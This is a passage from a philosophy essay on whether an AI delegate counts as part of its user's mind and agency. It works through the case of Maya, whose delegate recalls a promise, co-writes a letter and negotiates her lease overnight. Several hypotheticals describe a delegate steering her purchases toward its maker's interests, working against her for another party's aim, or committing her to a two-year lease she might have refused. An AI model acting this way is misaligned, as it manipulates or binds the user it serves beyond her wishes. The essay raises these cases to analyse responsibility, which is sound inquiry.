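The glue-and-trust conditions cover how easily information gets from the resource to the person and how readily she accepts it, but not which of the two controls the other. This omission didn't matter for a notebook, which controls nobody. But an AI delegate could meet the first three conditions perfectly while steering Maya towards whatever its maker wanted her to buy. Oliveira's requirement that an AI system be subordinate to the person and have an off-switch would exclude the demon. If we add it, though, what counts as part of Maya depends heavily on who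 is in charge as well as on closeness.

### Only what she is thinking now

Gertler uses the robot and the demon as part of a larger argument. She agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's notebook entries play the same role as standing beliefs in his brain, and that whatever plays the same role as a mental state is one. If standing beliefs in the brain are mental states, then the notebook is part of Otto's mind. She finds this conclusion unacceptable, so she rejects the assumption that standing beliefs are mental states. In her view, only occurrent states (the sensations, thoughts and desires a person is having now) belong to the mind proper. Other states are mental only in a derivative sense, because they can become occurrent or influence what becomes occurrent.

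The published paper, *Overextending the mind?* (Gertler 2007), reaches the same conclusion but puts more weight on how much of the original argument survives. It defends modified versions of the parity principle and of the comparison between notebook entries and stored memories. It traces the error to an assumption that nearly everyone shares, which the draft had set out as a numbered premise. Unusually for a critic, Gertler treats records and memories alike and puts both outside the mind proper, whereas Rupert, and Adams and Aizawa, try to show that they differ. On this view, the delegate's record of Maya's promise is no further outside her mind than a memory in Maya's brain.

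One of Gertler's reasons is that people seem to have a special way of knowing their own minds. She imagines that Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and that they share a notebook and trust each other's entries. If each entry is a belief of both twins, then each can look up what the other believes in the same way he looks up what he believes himself. Similarly, anyone with Maya's password could ask the delegate what she promised and get the answer as fast as she does. Otto's satellite link is more private, since only he can call up the stored address just by wondering where the museum is. But Gertler argues that the stored address is private only because the thought it produces is.

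The view has serious drawbacks. Inga does not, strictly speaking, have the museum's address in her mind until she recalls it. Maya has no beliefs or intentions in the strict sense while she is in dreamless sleep, so the bargaining cannot express any. But the view also has an advantage, because without it, it is a small step to saying that people know what is on their phones before they look. For that reason, Palermos considers the similar view that people believe only what they are thinking at the moment.

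Clark and Chalmers object that this would shrink the self to a bundle of passing states with nothing to connect them over time. Gertler answers with the example of a car factory. Its cars form a unified class because they come from the same place, although the factory is not itself a car. In the same way, a person's thoughts could be unified by coming from one lasting organism, even if the organism's stored states are not part of the self. The answer is only a sketch, and an AI delegate complicates it. If half of Maya's thoughts on practical matters began as the delegate's suggestions, her thoughts on those matters would come from two sources. They could all still be Maya's thoughts, just as Elsa's are her own, but their common origin would explain less of what connects them.

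Excluding standing wishes and plans from the self seems to create the biggest problem for agency. What Maya wants from a home guides her for months, though she rarely thinks about it. If such wishes and plans are not part of her, the self that makes decisions exists only from moment to moment, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a delegate to act on her behalf for three years.

It is also unclear which states are occurrent. *Occurrent states* (2017) argues that the two usual accounts are inadequate. One equates occurrent states with conscious ones, and the other defines the remaining states, called standing states, as dispositions. In *A hypothesis*, a blog post on a later project, Gertler has not settled on a definition. She argues that if there is a deep difference between the mental and everything else, the special features of occurrent states explain it. She grants that standing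 states might still count as mental through their relation to occurrent ones. One commenter argues that they do, because we classify dispositions by what they lead to. For example, we call an ability musical because it leads to music.

On this milder view, Maya's memories count as part of her mind again, and the delegate's record of her promise may too, since both lead her to think of the hallway. The overnight bargaining still does not, because it had produced an agreement before she could think about it at breakfast. The verdict on the lease therefore does not depend on the part of Gertler's view that is hardest to accept.

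### Maya and Maya-plus-delegate

Elsa's worry makes sense because she and the demon are separate. Someone could accept this and add that together they form a larger mind. Harris distinguishes two versions of the extended mind thesis, the second of which allows for this view. In the first, Otto himself believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, and the notebook is part of what makes it true that he believes this. In the second, the belief belongs to a larger subject made up of Otto and the notebook, which Harris calls Otto+.

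*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* similarly distinguishes a narrow reading, on which outside things are proper parts of the agent's mind, from a broader one, on which the agent and the environment form a hybrid system. Clark and Chalmers encourage both readings. They say that Otto has the belief, but also that Otto is best regarded as a system that includes the notebook. Harris takes their "Otto" to refer to Otto+.

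Harris compares the second version to a well-known reply to John Searle. Searle imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book written in English, and said that the man does not understand Chinese. The reply is that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Likewise, Otto looks up the address and Otto+ remembers it. On this account, Rupert could be right that Maya learned about her promise by asking a question and reading the answer, and Clark and Chalmers could also be right that something remembered it.

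The second version also avoids crediting people with too much knowledge. Harris borrows Aizawa's case of Otis, a student who copies his chemistry textbook onto cards and reads from them in the exam. It seems wrong to say that Otis knows chemistry, but Otis+ might, just as a group may know more than any of its members. Likewise, any beliefs stored in emails that Maya never opened could belong to Maya+ without belonging to Maya.

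### Whether the self grows

Someone could accept all this and say that Maya has become Maya+, as a child becomes an adult. Miljana Milojevic defends a view of this kind using Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, on which a later person is the same as an earlier one if the right psychological connections join them and do not branch. She argues that the extended Otto, or Otto+, is Otto because he has the earlier Otto's memories and desires. Harris replies that the connections do branch. Once Otto has the notebook, the biological Otto and Otto+ are both continuous with the earlier Otto, so we cannot conclude from continuity that Otto+ is him.

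This reply may also imply that a memory implant creates a second person, since the patient with the implant and the patient considered without it would both be continuous with the earlier patient. Few people would accept that conclusion. The connections branch only if there are already two subjects, which Milojevic would deny.

Harris has two other reasons that do not depend on branching. First, members of a ship's navigation team belong to a system that may have its own knowledge, but no sailor becomes the team. Second, if Otto had become Otto+, his memory would be fine, but he still has a poor memory and uses the notebook to cope with it. A defender could answer that an artificial leg lets a person walk even though it does not undo the amputation. Both positions seem reasonable for a notebook. The team comparison is more persuasive for an AI delegate, because the delegate, like a sailor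 and unlike a leg, can continue the job when the other member leaves.

### Who accepted the lease

If Harris is right, the argument from coupling to agency fails even if coupling makes the delegate part of an agent. The delegate is part of Maya+. If a whole does whatever its parts do, then Maya+ accepted a two-year lease. But this shows that Maya accepted it only if Maya and Maya+ are the same agent, which Harris denies.

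Being part of Maya+ does not make the agreement Maya's own act, because the acts of a whole do not automatically belong to each of its parts. When a jury convicts a defendant by majority, a juror who voted to acquit has not convicted anyone. Maya did less than that juror, who heard the evidence. There may be other grounds for holding her to the agreement, such as the authority she gave, but a person can give an agent authority without forming a larger agent with it.

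It is not obvious that Maya+ exists. Rupert would say that Maya, the delegate and the exchanges between them already explain everything, so there is no need to posit a further thinker. Baker (2009), in *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis*, raises a different objection to identifying people with extended systems, which is that their parts come and go. Baker thinks this leaves no lasting agents at all. On Harris's version, the objection doesn't apply to Maya, who stays the same person throughout, but it does apply to Maya+, because the company may replace the underlying model every few months. Still, the records persist, and a business can remain the same agent while its staff and software change.

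A business also has procedures for making a decision, such as a vote or a director's signature. Maya+ had no such procedure on the night of the lease, when the delegate decided while Maya slept. If Maya would have refused the two-year term, it is hard to see how the pair agreed to it. The simplest description is that the delegate accepted it for her. The letter is a better candidate for a joint act, because Maya and the delegate kept responding to what the other had just written.

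*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) supports the simpler description. It defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out actions on a user's behalf, and says such assistants are not "merely" parts of the user's extended mind. This matters partly because an assistant, unlike a notebook, has enough autonomy to act against what its user, its developer or society expects. The paper adds that assistants are not agents in the human sense of acting intentionally from beliefs and desires.

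Something can go against a person's wishes without being a separate agent. Maya's diaphragm does so when she hiccups, and an old habit of agreeing with landlords might too. The delegate differs because it could work against her competently, over many steps, to achieve an aim that somebody else had given it. The word "merely" also allows for the same system to be an agent in some tasks and a part of its user's mind in others.

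### Extended people and teams

Hernandez-Orallo and Vold have a notation for that possibility. They write A[E] for a person A who is extended by a system E and still acts as one individual, A + E for the collective formed when the two work together as two parties, and A ← E for cases where the system takes over from the person. They call E a cognitive extender if it is coupled to a person in a way that enables or improves her thinking, and if at least all of the improvement disappears when E does. "At least all" covers people whose own abilities have wasted away, so that they do worse without the extender than they did before they had it.

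Their example is translation. Someone who has a machine translate a whole novel has outsourced the job. Someone who knows a little of both languages can instead work through the text with an interactive system, correcting what makes no sense, and may produce a better translation than either would alone. In that case the system extends her. They add that the system must lack autonomy, because otherwise the two would be collaborating.

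Disappearance of the benefit cannot be what separates an extender from a helper, since a client also loses the benefit of her lawyer when the lawyer leaves. The close coupling and the lack of autonomy have to do that. Applied to Maya, they give a different answer for each task:

| Task | What Maya does | Closest relation |
|---|---|---|
| The promise about the hallway | She asks the question and acts on the answer | A[E] |
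| The letter | She accepts, deletes and redirects suggestions throughout | A[E] |
| The lease | She sets the ceiling on the rent beforehand | A ← E, or A + E if setting the ceiling counts as taking part |

The letter case resembles the interactive translation, and the lease case resembles the novel. The hallway case is less clear than it appears in the table, because the delegate decides which messages to search and how to word the answer. But it does so in response to her question, and nothing further happens until she acts.

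Read strictly, the requirement that extenders not be autonomous excludes Hernandez-Orallo and Vold's own examples. They say that a parent can extend a child, and parents are autonomous. Their list of what AI might extend includes planning, and mentions systems that answer a person's emails or find the best way to tell somebody that he has lost his job. The requirement works better if it applies to the task rather than to whoever or whatever performs it. Maya's delegate can then extend her in the afternoon and replace her at night, just as a parent extends a child's speech by supplying a word the child is looking for, but decides on the child's behalf when choosing a school.

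People have reasons to prefer one answer or the other. According to Hernandez-Orallo and Vold, whatever an extended person creates should belong to her alone, whereas the members of a collective would share it. Being an extended person would therefore help Maya if the delegate's maker claimed rights in her letter. But an extended person would also plausibly remain responsible for what she does, which reduces the developer's responsibility. They warn that companies may use extended humans to get around rules against autonomous systems. A firm could, for example, call its bargaining agent an extension of the customer to make the customer responsible for a bad lease.

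Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of an AI extender to the original glue-and-trust conditions because it does not require a person to endorse answers automatically. Maya can check what the delegate tells her and still be extended by it, and her checking even helps to show that she is in control. They think the important questions are then how coupling affects the person when she is without the system and what the two achieve together, both of which psychologists can measure. But a delegate that performs brilliantly with Maya and leaves her helpless without it could be either an extender or a very good agent she has come to depend on.

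### A skill that moves out

*The Extracted Mind* (Loock, 2024) offers another way to describe what happens when Maya stops haggling and lets the delegate do it. It proposes that advanced tools can take over certain mental states, processes and skills without becoming part of the mind. On this view, cognition is usually bounded, but parts of it can move outside, away from its core. Loock presents this as a third position beside extended cognition and the view that cognition stays inside the organism, and as an even stronger criticism of extended cognition. Loock also gives criteria for extraction, which are meant to override the conditions for extension in these cases.

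A test of this kind might ask whether the skill still works without the person who had it. Otto's notebook fails this test because nothing happens until he reads it. The skill files that Zhao describes seem to pass. Practitioners write their decision rules into these files, AI agents load them when needed, and registries and commercial marketplaces for them already exist. Zhao cites the files as evidence that people's thinking is moving into AI systems. But a negotiator who put her methods in a skill file could sell it to the landlord. His delegate would then bargain as she does, and nobody would say that she was bargaining for him. Once a skill can be transferred this way, the fact that it came from her mind does not make each use of it an exercise of her mind.

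When the negotiator writes a skill file, she copies her skill and still has it, just as a cook who publishes a recipe can still cook. "Extraction" suggests that the skill leaves her. That would happen only if she stopped practising because the file made practice unnecessary, which could be years later or never.

If the delegate learned to bargain by watching Maya, the lease fits extraction better than extension. But a general-purpose model would mostly have learned from millions of other people's negotiations, in which case hardly any of its skill came from her. This matters for the claim that she is still the one acting, because a person who says "it does what I would have done" is relying on a resemblance that may not come from her.

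### Which of them is the core

To speak of extension or extraction is to assume a core that the mind extends from or a skill leaves. Vold, in *The What And Where Of Mental States*, describes the usual picture, in which minds may be centrally located in the brain and body but sometimes reach beyond them. Clark says that thinking stays centred on the organism because the organism is currently the most active element. This fits a man with a notebook, and it fits writing before AI, when the writer, as *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) puts it, was the "organized center" of everything she used.

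But if activity makes something the core, an active delegate can replace the person as the core. Maya contributed one number in four hours of bargaining. Hernandez-Orallo and Vold's notation allows for this, since they say that a human could extend an AI system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* calls such cases human-extended machine cognition. If the delegate had woken Maya at two in the morning to ask whether she would accept a longer term, and then gone on bargaining, she would have been a source of information about her own preferences, and E[A] might have been a better description than A[E].

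Maya's skills cannot keep her at the centre for ever. In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo imagines an end point at which AI has every skill that humans have. A delegate could then do any step of Maya's planning, including the steps she still does herself, so whoever arranged the work could divide it between them in any way. If she were in a coma for a month, the delegate could pay her rent, reply to the landlord and renew the lease, and to an outsider her life would seem to go on much as before. But it would be strange to say that her mind was still at work while its core was inactive.

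A defender of the organism-centred view can drop the claim that Maya is the core because she is active. A conductor is central to a performance but plays no notes, and a patient under anaesthetic is central to an operation. Perhaps Maya is the core because the work is for her and she can redirect or end it. This fits the hallway and the letter, and also the lease if she could have woken up and stopped the bargaining. The defence is weaker if the delegate also shapes what she wants, because her directions may then partly repeat its own suggestions. It is also weaker if the company can redirect the delegate more easily than she can.

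Even where the argument succeeds, it does not show that the delegate is part of the person. A client is at the centre of her lawyer's work in the same sense. The lawyer is not part of her, even though the work is for her sake and she can change her instructions or dismiss the lawyer.

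## Whether feedback or experiments can tell a part from a cause

A client and her lawyer usually exchange a few messages and then work separately. When Maya wrote her letter, she and the delegate each reacted every few seconds to what the other had just written. Some philosophers think continuous feedback like this turns two things into one system. Others think we can find the parts of a mind with the same experiments scientists use to find the parts of any mechanism. If either method worked, we could settle whether the delegate is part of Maya's agency without first agreeing on a definition of cognition.

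### Loops that run both ways

The argument from feedback uses dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. Let $x$ be the state of Maya's thinking about the letter and $y$ the state of the delegate. While they are drafting, the way each one changes depends on both:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = g(x, y)$$

Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, argues that a pair like Maya and her delegate is a single system. One reason is that the pair has properties that neither member has alone, so there must be a larger thing that has them. The other is that nobody can divide the pair into a sender and a receiver, because what the delegate sends Maya already depends on what she has just sent it. Its suggestions are therefore not simply an input from outside.

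Palermos holds that continuous two-way interaction is both necessary and sufficient for extended cognition. This criterion excludes shopping lists and directory services, which do not interact with their users in this way, so it avoids Rupert's objection that Otto would believe every number in the telephone directory. It also makes the letter the strongest case among Maya's tasks, whereas the glue-and-trust conditions fit the hallway best. In the hallway, Maya asked one question and got one answer, much like someone calling directory assistance.

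### Two agents with one neuron each

Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, built a simulation to show that coupling can sometimes justify a claim about constitution. Two identical round agents move on an endless flat surface. Each makes a constant sound and has two sound sensors and two motors. Froese and colleagues evolved the agents' controllers artificially. In each generation, they scored 100 candidates, over ten trials each, on how well a pair got close and stayed close. They then copied the better candidates more often, with slight changes.

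The agents started with three artificial neurons each. Once they could find each other reliably, Froese and colleagues removed one neuron, let the agents evolve a little longer, and then removed another. To their surprise, agents with a single neuron could still do the task, by spiralling towards each other until they collided.

The number of neurons matters because a smooth system needs at least two changing quantities to cycle and at least three to be chaotic. A chaotic system follows fixed rules but never exactly repeats itself, and tiny differences in how it starts grow into large ones. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures that growth, and is positive when small differences grow and negative when they shrink.

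A neuron on its own quickly settled at a constant value, with an exponent of −0.414. When the two agents interacted, the same neuron's activity rose and fell without exactly repeating, and the exponent was 0.091. The neuron behaved like part of a system with three changing quantities, although it supplied only one. The agents' bodies also mattered. When Froese and colleagues let the agents pass through each other, the activity followed the same course until they would first have collided, about 175 time units in. It then died away, and the agents came to rest on top of each other.

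Randall Beer had earlier made a two-neuron network chaotic by feeding it a regular signal. Froese and colleagues require a part of a system to depend on the system's other processes as well as support them. They do not count the signal as part of the network, because nothing the network did affected the signal. Mathematically, the signal was an external parameter, not one of the system's variables.

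This distinction fits the lease well. Maya's ceiling on the rent influenced the bargaining all night, but the bargaining had no effect on the ceiling, so her contribution was a parameter. The delegate's feedback loop that night was with the landlord's side, where each offer led to a counter-offer. If feedback loops make two things one system, then for those four hours the delegate formed a system with the landlord's side and not with Maya.

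A defender could count Maya's evening instruction, the delegate's action and her response at breakfast as a slower feedback loop, but by that standard two friends who write to each other once a month would also form one system. Palermos can avoid this result because he requires continuous interaction, but the lease then doesn't meet his criterion.

### Whether two coupled systems remain two

Froese and colleagues admit that their model is extremely simple and that they did not search widely for other solutions. They do not expect every such pair of agents to become chaotic. They also say the model applies equally well to single cells and to birds singing duets. They see this generality as a strength, but it means the result is about interaction in general, and a further argument is needed to show that a particular interaction is thinking.

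A critic could answer with Adams and Aizawa's thermostat. Its metal strip, like the neuron, goes through a cycle it would not go through alone, but the expansion still happens only in the strip.

The two simulated agents were also identical, so any reason the loop gives for calling the second agent part of the first is an equally good reason for calling the first part of the second. Two different things cannot each be a smaller part of the other, so the loop can at most produce a larger system that contains both. In Maya's case, that system is the composite agent Maya+. The loop alone gives no more reason to call the delegate part of Maya than to call Maya part of the delegate.

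Critics can deny even that the larger system thinks. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* considers people who solve a problem together, each contributing knowledge and skill, and finds no reason to conclude that the group has cognitive processes of its own in any ordinary sense. Froese and colleagues mention guitar duets in which the players' brain rhythms become coupled. A critic can accept this finding and still say that the duet is the work of two guitarists, neither of whom has become part of the other.

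The larger system may also add nothing to the explanation. The simulation computed each neuron's activity from that neuron's own equation, together with rules for sound, movement and collisions. Someone who knew all of this could have predicted the chaos without supposing a single extended mind. Rupert makes the same point about the Scrabble player and her tiles. Froese and colleagues could reply that describing both agents and everything between them already describes the whole system. That seems right, but describing two separate thinkers and their conversation would also describe the whole system.

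### Constitution over time

This dispute rests on the assumption that nothing can be both a cause of a process and a part of it. The assumption is natural for objects like statues, because the bronze constitutes the statue at every moment, whereas the sculptor's work caused the statue and came before it. *Diachronic Constitution* argues that this is the wrong model for dynamical systems, which become organised over time as their parts interact. In such systems, continuous causation in both directions constitutes the overall pattern.

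A tango, for example, unfolds over time and exists only because each partner's step causes the other's next one. Together, these steps make up the dance. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, calls this kind of relation constitutive causality and concludes that causal factors may, in the right circumstances, be constituents of cognition.

If Kirchhoff is right, a suggestion from the delegate could cause Maya's next phrase and also be part of the twenty minutes of composing, so a critic cannot exclude it just by showing that it is a cause. But Kirchhoff claims this only for the right circumstances, so it does not follow that every cause in a loop is a part. Even if a suggestion is part of the composing, it need not be part of Maya, just as a tango partner's steps are part of the dance but not part of the other dancer.

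### Changing the part and changing the whole

An electric toaster stops working the moment the current stops, but the generator at the power station is not part of how the toaster toasts. *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (Kaplan, 2012) uses this example to show that the strength of a connection cannot distinguish parts from background conditions. Kaplan proposes a test that the philosopher Carl Craver based on how neuroscientists identify the parts of a mechanism.

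The test is called mutual manipulability. Let $\psi$ stand for what the whole is doing and $\phi$ for what the possible part is doing. Craver requires $\phi$ to take place within the stretch of space and time that $\psi$ occupies. He then adds two conditions:

- *Bottom-up.* If an ideal intervention sets $\phi$ to the value $\phi_1$, then $\psi$ takes the value $f(\phi_1)$, or a probability distribution over such values.
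- *Top-down.* If an ideal intervention sets $\psi$ to the value $\psi_1$, then $\phi$ takes the value $g(\psi_1)$, or a probability distribution over such values.

An ideal intervention changes its target directly and affects the other variable only through that target.

Kaplan's main illustration is research on touch in monkeys. In the 1960s, researchers made a monkey's skin vibrate and found cells in one area of the brain that fired in time with the vibration. Thirty years later, another team trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster. When the team replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those cells, the monkeys judged just as well. Scientists concluded that the cells are part of the mechanism because engaging the animal in the task changed the cells' activity, and stimulating the cells gave the animal something to judge.

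Gravity fails the test because reaching for something does not change it, even though people reach less accurately when experimenters double or halve it. A bluefin tuna swims about seven times as fast as its muscles alone should allow, partly by making small whirlpools with its tail and pushing off them. Altering the whirlpools would change how the tuna swims, and swimming creates the whirlpools, so Kaplan counts them as parts of the swimming mechanism even though they are outside the fish. The wake of a passing ship may also help the tuna along, but it is not a part, because the tuna's swimming does not change it.

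Kaplan thinks Otto's notebook provisionally passes the test. If someone changed the entry to 56th Street, Otto would go there. If someone gave Otto a memory task, he would probably add to the notebook or rewrite some of it. Kaplan stresses that this is only a thought experiment and that real interventions would be better evidence.

### Experiments on Maya and her delegate

An experimenter could run the test on each of Maya's tasks:

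| Task | Change the delegate | Change what Maya is doing |
|---|---|---|
| The hallway | It tells her she promised a new carpet, and she buys carpet | She tries to recall the promise, and it searches her mail |
| The letter | It suggests more formal phrases, and her letter becomes more formal | She decides to complain, and its suggestions become complaints |
| The lease, during the night | It insists on one year, and she finds a different lease at breakfast | Someone disturbs her sleep, and the bargaining carries on unchanged |

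The letter easily passes the test. In the hallway case, the result depends on which possible part is being tested. The delegate's search passes because it starts when Maya tries to remember, but the old email to the landlord fails because recalling the promise does not change it. Kaplan similarly treats the wall that a gecko climbs as a background condition, because a different surface would change the gecko's grip but gripping does not change the wall.

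The lease example fails the test if the experimenter considers only the night. The experimenter could instead consider the whole process of Maya renewing her lease, from when she set the ceiling until breakfast. Then a lower ceiling would have changed the delegate's offers, and different offers would have changed the lease. But the landlord also passes this version of the test, because his replies depended on what Maya wanted and her lease depended on his replies. Kaplan says that the relevant science should fix the timescale, but it is unclear which science could determine when a lease renewal begins and ends.

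Kaplan treats passing the test as sufficient for being a part but not necessary, so a delegate that fails it could still be a part. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, think Kaplan misreads Craver, who also gives a condition for ruling things out. They point out that on Kaplan's reading, experiments could support extended cognition but never count against it.

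### Why nobody can change only the whole

Baumgartner and Wilutzky raise a deeper objection. Like most people in the debate, they assume that a mental process depends on its parts without being identical to them, and that it cannot change unless at least one part changes too. They also assume that a whole and its parts do not cause each other, since causes and effects must be separate things. So anyone who changes the whole must also change a part by a separate route. They call such an intervention "fat-handed", like a hand too big to press one key at a time.

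But the top-down condition requires an ideal intervention, one that changes the part only by changing the whole. If the delegate's suggestions were part of Maya's composing, no such intervention would be possible, so only things that were not part of her composing could strictly pass the test. The same reasoning applies to her brain, so the test would imply that no process in her head is part of her thinking either. Baumgartner and Wilutzky take this as a sign that the test is flawed.

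An obvious fix is to allow fat-handed interventions when the two things they affect are a whole and what it depends on. But the experimenter must then already know whether Maya's composing depends on the delegate in this way, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

Suppose an experimenter asks Maya to make her letter angrier, and the delegate's suggestions become angrier too. According to the extended view, the request changed her composing, which includes the delegate's suggestions. According to the embedded view, the request changed her thinking, so she typed something different, and the delegate responded to what she typed. Both views predict the same letter and suggestions.

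Baumgartner and Wilutzky suggest looking instead for a link that nobody can break. If the delegate's work is part of her composing, then any intervention that alters the delegate's work in a way that matters to the composing must affect both directly, rather than one through the other. Experimenters could refute a particular claim of parthood by finding such an intervention that doesn't affect both directly. But no number of experiments could prove the claim, because the same results could come from two separate things that always happen to have common causes.

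The choice would then depend on what makes a theory good. Treating the delegate as a part explains why the link never breaks and predicts that it never will, while treating it as a cause is simpler and fits better with existing psychology. Rupert's argument from conservatism relies on that fit with existing psychology, so the experiments would leave us with the same disagreement they were meant to replace.

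### When arms and legs pass the test

Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, thinks the test can survive this objection but needs changes. One change is to restore Craver's requirement that a part lie within the whole, which Kaplan leaves out. Being tired makes people sleep, and sleeping makes them less tired, so each can be used to change the other, but tiredness is not part of sleep. Without the requirement, Krickel says, Kaplan commits the coupling-constitution fallacy himself.

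Krickel also avoids fat-handed interventions by dividing the whole into phases. An earlier phase has to cause the part's activity, and that activity has to cause a later phase. When Maya types half a sentence, she triggers a suggestion, which causes her to rewrite the sentence. Each step is ordinary causation between separate events, which experimenters know how to test. The suggestion is still part of the twenty minutes of drafting because it happens during the drafting and connects one phase to the next.

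The repaired test counts too many things as parts. Kaplan had applied the original version to an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They kept glancing back at the pattern instead of memorising it, and took about three times as long when they had to keep their eyes still. Kaplan concluded that the eye movements were part of the mechanism. Krickel points out that the arm movements pass the test as well, since people with their arms held down could not move the blocks at all. By the same test, a person's legs are part of finding the way to a museum. Nobody thinks this shows that the mind extends into the legs, so Krickel calls the problem trivial extendedness.

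One suggested remedy is to require fine control. Stopping someone's heart would stop her from completing words in a psychology experiment, but no adjustment to her heartbeat would make her choose one word over another. The delegate does allow fine control, because changing "request" to "demand" in its suggestion could change the same word in Maya's letter. Requiring fine control therefore distinguishes the delegate from its electricity supply. But it does not exclude arms, because moving someone's arm slightly as she puts down a block slightly changes the pattern of blocks.

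Krickel's own remedy is to look at a general ability, not just one task. People can show that they remember a pattern in several ways, such as moving blocks or describing it aloud. A part counts as cognitive only if it is at work in every way of exercising the ability. Arms don't count, because people can describe a pattern without using them. Gestures may count, because people gesture on the phone and in the dark, gesture more as a problem gets harder, and do worse at some spatial problems when they are not allowed to gesture.

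If Maya can still write a decent letter with a pen in a waiting room, her ability to write letters does not always involve the delegate, so the delegate does not count as a cognitive part of her writing. If she can no longer write one without it, it may count. On this test, then, the delegate could become a cognitive part of her writing only if she lost the ability to write alone.

Krickel allows the parts of an ability to differ between kinds of people, because experts and beginners may remember in different ways, and so may someone with a memory chip in her brain. A defender could therefore define a kind of person who always writes with a delegate, and ignore the letter from the waiting room. But the same move would make a calculator or a favourite pen part of a person's ability, so the defender needs an independent reason to think that people with delegates are a different kind of writer.

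### Other ways to find the parts

Smart (2022), in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, agrees that there is no generally accepted way to identify the parts of a mechanism, but does not think that experiments are the only way to do it. Astronomers describe the mechanisms of stars without being able to intervene on them. Engineers know that the piston is part of an engine because they put it there. A company can likewise list the model, the stored records and the other software in its delegate. But that list covers only the product, and since no engineer designed Maya, there is no plan that shows whether the product is part of her thinking.

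Smart also describes a problem that would remain even if the parts were known. A person might use an AI system to think, or an AI system might use a person to think. The two arrangements could have the same components, connections and flow of information, and still differ in whose thinking it was. If that is possible, no experiment on causes and effects can decide between them. Smart considers whether the answer depends on who created the arrangement, who controls it or who deserves credit for the result, and leaves the question open.

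Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, proposes applying mutual manipulability to people who use language models. For the bottom-up condition, researchers would change the model's memory, context or training and see whether people reason differently. For the top-down condition, they would change people's goals or prompts and see whether the model's output and internal states change. The person and the model would also have to score highly on several of the philosopher Richard Heersmink's eight dimensions of integration. Biempica reports no results yet.

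Almost any use of a chatbot would pass the causal half of this proposal. A language model's output nearly always changes when the prompt changes, and a stranger who asks it one question may reason differently after reading the answer. The proposal would therefore have to rely mostly on the integration scores to tell parts from tools. They could show that Maya is much more closely integrated with her delegate than the stranger is with a chatbot. But researchers would still need a reason to count a tool as a part once it reaches a particular score. A person and her secretary of thirty years might also score highly.

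### Taking the AI away

The simplest experiment is to take the delegate away and see how well Maya does. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with chatbots in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes.

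The ordinary chatbot raised students' scores during practice by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with books and no chatbot. Students who had used the version with hints did about as well as the group with books.

Experienced professionals may lose some of their skill too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This was not a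 randomised experiment, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

These results matter to anyone deciding how much to rely on AI, but they do not show whether the AI was part of anyone's mind. We would expect people to do worse without the AI than with it whether it was part of the system that did the work or only a support.

Both views can also explain why some people did worse without the AI than if they had never used it. A defender of extended cognition can say that part of the skill had moved into the AI, so the person lost it when the AI was taken away. A critic can say that the students had learned less because the chatbot gave them answers, and that the doctors were out of practice. The students who practised with hints benefited a lot from the AI and showed no clear loss afterwards. This does not rule out that the AI was part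 of them, because people can lose the use of a real part of themselves and recover by relying on other parts.

Withdrawal is also only half of the bottom-up test. Kaplan notes that cutting off a person's oxygen ruins her thinking, although oxygen is a background condition. To tell a part from a background condition, researchers also have to change the thing in other ways and run the top-down test. Replacing Maya's delegate with an equally good one would show little about whether it is part of her agency, because surgeons replace parts of people and clients replace their lawyers.

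A more useful experiment would compare two ways of predicting what Maya and the delegate do together. Researchers could study Maya alone, recording how she responds to prepared suggestions, and study the delegate alone, giving it prepared drafts to complete. They would then combine the resulting models to predict a live session, including the mistakes, the pauses and the effect of changing one side halfway through.

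If the joined models predicted the session as well as any theory of the pair did, Rupert would have good evidence that one thinker and her outside help are enough to explain it. If a theory that treated Maya and the delegate as a single unit kept predicting things that the joined models missed, even after researchers improved those models, the extended view would have the explanatory advantage that Rupert says it lacks. That would not be proof, for the reasons Baumgartner and Wilutzky give, and the unit might still be Maya+ rather than Maya. The experiment would also work much better for the letter than for the lease, because the model of Maya would supply only one number for the lease.

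## Whether being a part would preserve the person's agency

If the experiments favoured the extended view and everyone agreed that the delegate was part of Maya, she might have stronger rights against anyone who tampered with it, but it would still be unclear whether she had agreed to the two-year lease. According to the agency-preservation claim, a person who hands decisions and actions to a delegate remains the one who decides and acts. The four-step argument for this claim rests on the assumption that a person does whatever any part of her does.

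### Damaging a device and injuring its user

Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with her person. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, develop this into an argument about assault. They begin with a precedent in UK law, under which bodily injury can include injury to the parts of a victim's body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They think these parts matter because of the faculties, whatever the parts are made of. Their argument has two premises:

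1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental and other faculties is personal assault.
2. External devices can partly constitute a person's mental faculties if they are properly integrated into her cognitive system.

They conclude that intentionally damaging such a device plausibly counts as assault. They don't try to prove that extended cognition is true, only to show what follows if it is. Even then, a court could resist the conclusion because the precedent mentions only parts of the body.

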